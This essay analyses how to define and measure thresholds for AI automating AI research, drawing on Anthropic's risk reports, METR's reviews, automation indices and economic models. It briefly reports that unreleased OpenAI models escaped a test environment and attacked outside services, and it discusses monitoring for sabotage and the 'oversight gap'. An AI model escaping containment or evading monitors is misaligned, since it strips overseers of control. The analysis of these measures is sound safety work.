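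A system can reach OpenAI's High level as an assistant, while researchers still choose which results to follow up. The assessor has to decide when its help is worth as much as an engineer's, which is hard if the two help in different ways. For example, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether they would rather have an engineer or a system that writes code ten times as fast but never detects that a training run is going wrong.

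Karnofsky's phrase "or the equivalent" lets strength at some tasks make up for weakness at others. A system that cannot pick out the promising results might follow up every result instead, and the research would advance just as well. The cost condition matters here because following up every result takes a lot of computing power. The second half of his tripwire, acceleration by any mechanism, can be met even if AI never takes over any researcher's job.

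### Limit evals

Karnofsky complained that the companies' early thresholds left much open to interpretation about how to test for them. He proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that someone could in principle run and use within about a year. For biological weapons, the limit eval might test whether an AI model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon.

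Limit evals are slow and expensive, so a company would mostly use quicker, cheaper tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of these would presumably fail the limit eval too. A model that passes might or might not have the dangerous capability, so the company would need a harder test. Even passing the limit eval would not prove that the model has the capability, because a model can do well under controlled conditions and badly outside them. But the company would then have no practical way left to rule the capability out, and Karnofsky argues that it should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

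A limit eval for replacing an entry-level researcher might put the AI system on a real research team for six months. The system would get the same assignments from the same managers as several new employees, and someone would log all the help each received. This trial would fit the threshold closely, but a company that releases a new model every few months would often have replaced the model before the trial ended.

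### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the company's automated tests. According to the system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, it had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so they no longer helped to rule out a high level of autonomy (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *Special edition*). One of these tests was to make low-level code run faster. The model scored 427, according to a blog post by the company SmarterX, well above the 300 that Anthropic took to represent 40 hours of human work.

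Anthropic had no limit eval to turn to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the argument, which has roughly these steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
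2. It is therefore not close to automating AI R&D as a whole.
3. AI R&D is an early proxy for other fields, so the model is not close to automating R&D in those either.
4. The risk from automated R&D is therefore very low for now.

The main evidence for the first step was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements in tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it act on a computer. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

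Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then contacted the five to ask what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report said "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but one of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up.

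Nearly a third of the respondents therefore first gave an answer that Anthropic did not accept as final. If Anthropic's explanation is right, at least some of them had misread the threshold, even though they worked at the company, used the model and knew what entry-level researchers there do. Outsiders are unlikely to agree on what the threshold means if the staff do not.

The same employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152 percent and a median of 100 percent, so half or more of them thought it had at least doubled their output. SmarterX adds that, according to staff, the model could handle days of autonomous work but could not manage week-long tasks by itself.

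These answers are compatible with the ones about replacement. An employee whose output rises by 700 percent produces eight times as much as before, so each piece of work still takes an eighth of the old time. If the employee spends that eighth deciding what to try next and noticing when the model has gone wrong, the model cannot do the job alone. We cannot tell from the productivity figures whether this explains the answers about replacement, and an employee could also have overestimated the gain.

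### METR's review

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the risk report in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think that Anthropic's evidence established this. It raised no objections that it rated critical, meaning serious enough to make it doubt the main conclusion.

| Objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability from 0 to 50 percent | Significant |
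| Employees may not be calibrated about AI's effects on their work | Significant |
| AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue for its claim that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original version) |
| The title and wording of the survey may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
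| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements | Minor (original version) |

The objection about the answer options is probably the most damaging to the survey. Fifteen people who each saw a 45 percent chance of a drop-in replacement within three months, a serious risk, would have given the same answers as fifteen who each saw a 1 percent chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1 percent), or letting people write any percentage.

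The small sample was only a minor problem for the same reason. If 16 randomly chosen employees had all answered "no" from the start, up to about 17 percent of the staff could still have thought otherwise, at 95 percent confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but a thousand people choosing "below 50 percent" would leave the probability just as unclear as 16 did.

Finer answer options, such as "3 percent" instead of "below 50 percent", would help only if people can estimate such probabilities, which METR also doubts. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical that people judge such effects well. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge how much its performance could improve with better tools.

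An employee could easily infer from the survey's framing which answer the company expected. METR pointed out that the survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and that its opening described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The label above the crucial question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

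The objection about acceleration would apply even to a perfect survey. METR's example is an AI system that does all the engineering, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Such a system would not fully automate AI research, but it could still make progress dramatically faster. Anthropic's inference from "cannot replace a researcher" to "low risk" overlooks systems like this, which the second half of Karnofsky's tripwire would cover.

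METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that was not in the original risk report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any of those fields. Anthropic had also sent METR benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

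Some of this evidence came after Anthropic had released the model, so it was useful to a reviewer in May but unavailable to a company deciding in February. The evidence also supports the claim about risk better than the claim about the job, because outsiders would notice if a model automated a whole scientific field but might not notice if it could do the work of one new employee at Anthropic.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The updated version leaves out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the relevant passages, by clarifying that one person had never answered directly and by adding the word "modest". It keeps the more serious objections, about the answer options, calibration and acceleration. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, under an arrangement that METR hopes to change, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

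Anthropic had said that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". METR's recommendations included larger and more neutral surveys, reporting how long each participant had used the model, and measures that might give earlier warning, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency, though none of these would replace a trial of the model in the job.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

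In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure based on tasks. It said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates each task on a scale of automation levels (AL). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions of the highest levels:

- At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
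- At AL4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works fully autonomously, with no person involved.

More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had compiled its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks from published literature and brainstorming, as a first attempt at an O*NET for the field. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic instead sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

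A task list drawn from work records is likely to include small tasks that nobody would think of while brainstorming. But a sample from July 2026 describes research that AI had already changed, so the index has some of the problems of an updated task list. If researchers drop a kind of work because Claude does it badly, that work disappears from the next sample and the score goes up.

Having Claude rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method that other companies could use. A rater that was too generous in both months would distort the change in Claude's share of the work less than the share itself. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is therefore probably better evidence than the 26 percent alone, if Anthropic rated both months the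 same way.

AL4 is a closer description of an entry-level researcher's job than AL5, because new researchers also work from a high-level brief under supervision. Anthropic's old threshold therefore depends on the share of entry-level tasks at AL4, but the 26 percent covers all AI R&D, including work that no new employee would do.

The word "most" in the definition of AL4 also means that the index can be higher when researchers have more work left to do. Suppose Claude does 90 percent of each of 20 two-hour tasks, and a researcher does the remaining 12 minutes of each. Every task is at AL4, so the index is 100 percent, but the researcher has to work on all 20 tasks, for four hours in total. Now suppose Claude does 19 tasks with no help and cannot start the twentieth. The index is lower, at 95 percent, although the researcher has to work on only one task, for two hours.

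Supervision can also mean very different things. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. These monitors look for dangerous actions, so the numbers don't measure how carefully researchers read the results. They do show that a system can count as supervised when people see very little of what it does. Reading the output slows the work down, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

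### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its own goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. As with Anthropic's index, the company judged its own system by its own measurements.

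The definition covers only tasks that somebody has already defined, so it avoids some of the problems with a threshold based on replacing a researcher. But a system could meet it without being able to do everything an intern does. Interns also have to work out what a vague assignment means, ask the right colleague, and learn enough over a summer that they need less help by the end.

The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, so a task could count as a success when a person had helped. Even if the agents had succeeded at every task of that length, they would have done fewer than half of them unaided. At an 80 percent success rate, they would have done fewer than 40 percent unaided.

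Human interns need interventions too, probably on more than half of their day-long tasks, so the figure does not show that the agents are worse than interns. It also does not show how long the interventions took or how senior the people who intervened were.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress". Unlike an "intern", a "researcher" would presumably also choose which problems to work on. That is harder to test because people often cannot tell for months whether a choice was good.

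### Two research questions, and what they can show

Kirgis and colleagues studied this harder part of the job in a July 2026 paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both results.

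Two failures are weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail both attempts a quarter of the time. At 95 percent confidence, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that agents could not reliably do open-ended research in mid-2026, but almost no evidence about whether they could do it occasionally.

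The choice of judges also matters. The original authors knew the questions better than anybody else and could notice flaws that an outside reviewer would miss, but they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the same questions themselves. Comparing the AI with people would require human researchers to work on the same two questions from the same starting point, and judges who did not know whose work they were reading. Some of the human results would probably fail too, since leading conferences reject most submissions.

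Case studies are more useful for finding out which parts of a job are hard to automate. Here the agents completed the engineering, which takes up much of a researcher's week, but the work still failed as research. They might have done well on an average of task scores weighted by hours. This also resembles METR's example in which AI does all the execution while people set the direction, so it is compatible with a large acceleration of research.

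Tests with a known answer can miss the difference. In CORE-Bench, an AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic notes that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but the agents in the two cases had to produce findings that an expert would accept, with no published result to match.

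Neither case tests the entry-level threshold directly. A new researcher rarely has to carry out an open-ended project alone, and their company would expect a senior colleague to discard weak ideas early. An agent might therefore fail both projects and still be as useful as a new employee. More cases would help most if they also recorded what happened when a researcher gave the agent an hour of advice halfway through.

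### What changed by November 2026

METR later had far more access to Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where it had internal data on training and unreleased models and interviewed staff. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

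Employees using the best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, around twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. The polls also don't measure whether AI can replace a researcher, because they asked how much it helped people who were still doing their jobs.

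Readers have to take more of this on trust than they did in May. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. In his reply, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he also read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

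METR also reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, from August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In May METR had objected mainly to the evidence, but now it also doubted Anthropic's verdict on the early warning threshold. It thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed that threshold.

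Anthropic has since declared a threshold met, but that threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress and does not refer to a job. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company did so in a filing of 10 November, based on "what we expect from future models". In a system card from the day before, Anthropic stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic could make both statements without deciding whether Claude can do the job of an entry-level researcher.

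## Thresholds based on measured effects

An assessor could also measure what changes when people use an AI system, instead of testing the system on a list of tasks. If a law firm closes twice as many cases a week with the system as without it, the assessor has a result without listing a paralegal's tasks, setting pass marks or choosing a rule for combining the scores. Tasks the system can't do still affect the result, because a case can't close until, for example, someone gets the witness's signature. The assessor still has to choose which effect to measure and what to compare it with, and show that the system caused the effect.

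Some effects are weak evidence of ability. A company could reach the $100 billion profit figure from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft through better advertising, while a rival with a better system made a loss.

### What to measure, and against what

| Measure | What the assessor observes | Comparison | How the remaining tasks enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of research | Progress per year, such as the fall in computing power needed for a given test score | Earlier years | They slow everything that has to wait for them |
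| Output per worker in a randomised trial | Work finished, or time taken | Similar work done without AI, with chance deciding which is which | People do them in both groups, so they limit the gain |
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all research costs | Earlier years | The pay of the people who do them counts as labour |
| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent on coding, meetings, checking AI output and so on | The same staff earlier | They fill more of the week |
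| Wages and employment | Pay and headcount | Earlier years, or similar workers whom AI affects less | They keep people employed, and may raise their pay |

The speed of research is the measure closest to what the safety thresholds are about, but the result depends on which stage of the process one measures. In the software studies, AI increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases. A fall in the computing power needed to reach a given test score doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising. Scoring 50 percent on a test could take less computing power every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75 percent.

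A randomised trial gives the best evidence that AI caused a difference, but it measures the effect on individuals. If AI doubles the output of 20 researchers in a trial, giving it to all 2,000 may not double the company's output, because they would all be competing for the same computers. Trials also get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to spend months working without it.

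Capital's share can move for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million on researchers and $5 million on computing. If it buys another $15 million of computing for one large training run, capital's share rises from 50 to 80 percent without any automation. If instead AI takes over most of the work and the laboratory raises salaries by half to keep the people who do the rest, the share falls from 50 to 40 percent.

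How workers spend their time depends directly on which tasks are left for them to do. A paralegal, for example, may end up spending the whole week on witness statements. But tracking software cannot record how hard someone is concentrating, or what they figure out on the walk home.

Headcount is the least sensitive of these measures. In the earlier example with 20 law firms, the same AI system could leave either 20 paralegals or one specialist employed.

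### Fourteen metrics for AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They include versions of all the measures in the table, though salaries appear only as one possible sign of a researcher's performance. Most of the other metrics concern oversight. For example, a company would record the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, how often its monitoring catches an AI system told to sabotage an experiment, and which actions AI may take without a person's approval.

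Chan and colleagues want to track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Neither a task list nor a measure of research speed captures this gap. A laboratory could double its pace while people read every result or almost none, and the second case would be much more dangerous.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that several of the metrics are hard to interpret alone. Headcount could stay high, or even rise, as long as the work still needs people for something, such as setting the direction of research. Staff surveys can understate AI's effect because researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI has fully taken it over, and so leave it out when they estimate how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would be seriously concerned, for example,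 if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common.

Companies already have the data for some of these metrics, including headcount and spending on computing. They may not want to publish it, because it shows competitors what they are working on. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into figures for the whole industry. Combined figures would protect companies' secrets, but they could hide that one company was far ahead.

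### A sustained twofold acceleration

Anthropic's criterion for acceleration is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. This covers METR's case of an AI system that dramatically speeds up research without replacing anyone. But it requires three judgements that a job-based threshold does not.

A threshold that requires AI to double the pace of progress could mean twice the pace of earlier years or twice the pace there would be now without AI. These differ if research is getting harder. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI doubles it. Progress then continues at the old pace, so an assessor would see no acceleration in the trend, even though AI is responsible for half of all progress. This is a realistic possibility. IFP, an American policy think tank, notes in a report on automated AI research that even full automation might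 only keep progress on its current trend.

It is hard to tell how much of a speedup AI caused, because companies also buy more computing power and hire more people while they adopt AI. Suppose progress is 2.4 times as fast as before. If the extra computing alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI's contribution is 2.4 / 1.5 = 1.6, which is below the threshold. If the extra computing alone would have made it only 1.2 times as fast, AI's contribution is 2.0, which meets the threshold. Nobody observes what the extra computing would have done alone. Chan and colleagues list the same difficulty for measures of computing efficiency, which do not separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs.

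A single good model could be luck, so the assessor has to wait for more models to see whether a speed-up lasts. The trends available so far are inconclusive. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The two could be measuring different things, and neither trend alone shows that AI is the cause.

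Even if staff estimates such as the 12-fold productivity gain in Anthropic's polls were accurate, an assessor could not use them alone to determine whether research had doubled in speed, because research also needs computing power. If researchers' work and computing have equal weights in the CES formula, and the amount of computing stays the same, a 12-fold rise in researchers' output makes research about 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, it makes research 1.85 times as fast, and no increase in researchers' output could double the speed. The same poll result could therefore put Anthropic well above its criterion or just short of it, depending on the elasticity.

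#### Passing one threshold and failing the other

The 20-task job shows how much the two kinds of threshold can differ. In each row of the table, the paralegal's original work takes 40 hours a week, clients bring as many cases as the firm can handle, and the firm spends no time on checking.

| What the system does | Tasks done without a person | Output compared with before | 95 percent of tasks? | Twice the output? |
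|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does 19 of 20 two-hour tasks | 95% | 20 times | Yes | Yes |
| Does 19 tasks, but the twentieth takes 24 of the 40 hours | 95% | 1.7 times | Yes | No |
| Does 19 of 20 two-hour tasks, but witnesses are free only two hours a week | 95% | The same | Yes | No |
| Finishes no task, but cuts the time for each from two hours to 50 minutes | 0% | 2.4 times | No | Yes |

In the third row, the firm gains 38 free hours but no extra cases. A laboratory would be in this position if AI wrote all the code but the experiments still had to wait for computers. The system in the last row never replaces anybody and would look like a failure on a task list. Whether it is a risk depends on what people do with the extra output.

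### Competence and coordination

Most of the effects discussed so far occur within one laboratory or firm. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind essay also titled *The Economics of Intelligence*, considers effects on whole markets. In a note about the essay, Imas writes that the project defines thresholds, such as "minimal AGI", by how they transform the economy.

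The model behind the essay is in a working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which separates two abilities. Competence, or skill at particular kinds of work, raises what each member of a firm produces. Coordination, or the ability to work with others, determines how large a firm can grow before extra members get in each other's way.

A small example in the paper has 14 people:

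| Role | Number | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Average each skill across the members of a firm.
2. Combine the two averages into the firm's competence, L, using the CES formula with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. A coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8, because weak writing holds back strong coding. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5.
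3. Average the members' coordination, c.
4. Output per member in a firm of m members is L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1). The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below 1, the last term is the cost of coordinating.
5. Output per member is highest when m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1. With coders and writers this gives firms of six.

Twelve coders in two firms of six produce a total of 59.5. Six coders and six writers in two mixed firms produce 165.3, although nobody is better at any task. Adding the two coordinators raises the best firm size to seven and the total to 182. The coordinators would score lowest on any test of individuals, but they earn 2.41 each, which is more than a coder earns in a firm of coders. The specialists earn 4.15 each.

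AI then enters at a cost of 1 per copy. Copies of one model have the same strengths and weaknesses, so extra copies do not fill each other's gaps as the writers do for the coders. Imas and colleagues define four regimes. Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both coding and writing. Supercooperative AI has a coordination score above 1, so a larger firm always produces more per member. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is both supercompetent and supercooperative, and also coordinates better than any person.

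Wages for the first two regimes appear in 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet:

| | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage | What happens to the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 people work |
| Minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 people work |
| Supercompetent AI | 0.39 | 0.48 | Specialists move to a small niche market, and AI firms hire the coordinators |

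With minimal AGI, nobody loses a job, but specialists' pay falls by 30 percent. Under the formula, seven copies of an AI with a competence of 1.69 and coordination of 0.78 produce about 4.9 units of output each, so an all-AI firm breaks even at a price of about 0.20 per unit, below the previous price of 0.30. Human teams are still much more productive, but they now have to sell at close to the AI firms' price, which roughly explains the fall in pay.

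According to 新智元, jobs can disappear in two ways. When coordination stays at 0.96 and competence rises from 3 to 3.4, the number of human specialists in mixed firms falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero. When competence stays at 4 and coordination improves, all 12 specialists keep their jobs until AI passes a critical point and then lose them at once, so an assessor tracking employment would get no warning.

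Imas concludes that the effects of AI will probably show up in wages before employment. The model supports this for the move to minimal AGI, but wages are hard to interpret. The working paper splits each change in wages into the effect of the technology on existing firms and the effect of firms reorganising, and finds that the second can reverse the first. Stable pay could therefore reflect either weak AI or two large effects that cancel out.

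The definitions of these regimes compare AI's scores with people's scores, or with 1, so they are not really effect-based thresholds, despite Imas's description. Those scores matter in the model because wages or market structure change when AI crosses them. To apply the definitions, somebody still has to measure competence and coordination, which requires deciding which skills to test and how to combine them.

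Still, coordination is a useful addition to a task list, which usually leaves it out. For real AI teams, 新智元 gives estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for the same kind of exponent as c, which measures how output grows with team size. In tests that the working paper cites, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 percent. These results suggest that AI was well short of the threshold of 1. They don't show how AI compares with people, because Imas and colleagues made up the human scores for the example.

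The wages are also illustrations. Imas and colleagues call their output formula a little "ad hoc" and stress that the scenarios are not forecasts. The results depend heavily on the price of computing. If a copy cost 0.5 instead of 1, the all-AI firm could break even at about 0.10, and human wages would fall much further without any change in what AI can do.

### Can anyone confirm an effect in time?

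Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI can only be identified in retrospect. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, but a definition has to be about the system itself. The effects also depend on products, training, laws and how organisations change, so when a company releases a system, it is not yet settled whether that system will transform anything. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the first nuclear weapon, whose builders could see at once that it worked and whose effects followed within weeks.

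This seems right for economic effects. The three outcomes for the paralegals came from the same AI system, and nobody could have told from examining it which one would occur. Waiting for the statistics works for a payment that falls due when labour's share of income drops below 50 percent, but not for a safeguard.

The argument is weaker for AI research. A company that builds a model can use it the same day, with staff who already know how to work with such systems and no customers to persuade. The delay between ability and effect may be weeks instead of decades. But some delay remains, and the requirement that the effect be "sustained" adds to it. If the pace of progress has doubled and the assessor needs a year of data to confirm it, the company makes two years of progress, at the old pace, before the confirmation. If the pace doubles again over the course of that year, the company makes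 nearly three.

A company can act on a forecast instead of waiting to measure the effect, as Anthropic did when it declared the acceleration threshold met in November. But the obvious evidence for a forecast of acceleration is which research tasks the next model will be able to do, so the company would again be relying on a list of tasks, this time to predict the effect.

Forecasts of which tasks AI will be able to do are not enough to predict when it will reach a threshold based on measured effects. IFP cites a simple model from METR in which AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Research could become enormously faster if the remaining tasks took negligible time, but it might not even double in speed if they included waiting for a three-month training run.

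### Ways to get an earlier warning

#### Pairing a task threshold with an effect threshold

Karnofsky's tripwire already has this form, since a system can trip it either by doing the tasks of AI research or by accelerating that research. Meeting either condition should be enough for a safeguard, because all four systems in the 20-task table would then trigger it, and the three that meet only one condition, or meet it in a way that seems harmless, are worth a closer look. The drawback is more false alarms, such as the system that does 95 percent of the tasks but doesn't speed anything up.

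If a threshold decides a payment or a public claim to have built AGI, it may be better to require both a share of tasks and a measured effect. Neither side could then win on a technicality, for instance by splitting tasks to raise the share. But such a threshold would usually be met too late to serve as a safeguard.

Setting the pair in advance may also make agreement easier. IFP observes that some disagreements about slowing AI research come from different predictions about how fast it can go. People who expect no dangerous speed-up should not mind a rule that applies only if one occurs, so they may be able to agree on a concrete threshold with people who are worried.

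#### Taking away the human help

One of Chan and colleagues' metrics compares people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working alone on the same research tasks. This could give an earlier warning than either half of the pair. Suppose the three groups have a month each:

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects finished this year | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Projects finished next year | 4 | 12 | 11 |

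Between the two years, the gain from adding AI to a human team rises only from 2.5 times to 3 times. The last column shows a much larger change, from AI that needs people for nearly everything to AI that hardly needs them. A company can run as many copies of that AI as it has computers for. An assessor who measured only the speed of human teams would miss this change.

The trial also shows which of the tasks people still do matter, if the assessor removes one kind of help at a time. For example, people could stop correcting the AI's output for one month, then for another month correct it but not choose the next experiment. If results collapse only in the second month, choosing experiments is the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues add that the meaning of the comparison depends on what the people in the mixed team do. A better result from the mixed team indicates that supervision is still worth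 having only if those people mostly supervise the AI, rather than work on separate tasks in parallel.

Anthropic has run something close to such a trial. IFP describes an open-ended project on a problem in AI safety, in which models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Two people are a very small comparison group, and the project had a score that the models could try to raise, which much research lacks.

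A trial like this takes a month or more and requires a supply of experts, and chance differences between the people taking part make results hard to compare from year to year. It also has to withhold people's help while leaving them able to stop the system. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services in July 2026. The people who no longer help with the research should therefore still watch the agents, and the assessor should record any interruption as help.

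#### Leaving a safety margin

A company could also act before the effect reaches the dangerous level, for example at a 1.5-fold acceleration instead of a twofold one. How much extra time this gives the company depends on how fast the acceleration is growing. If the acceleration doubles every year, it rises from 1.5-fold to twofold in about five months.

The margin has to cover the time it takes to confirm the effect and put the safeguard in place. With annual doubling and six months to confirm, the company would have to start when the acceleration reached about 1.4. If the safeguard took another six months to build, the company would have to start at 1.0, before AI had produced any acceleration to measure. No margin on the measured effect would then be wide enough, so the company would have to begin work on the safeguard based on what AI can do in tests, including tests it does without human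 help.
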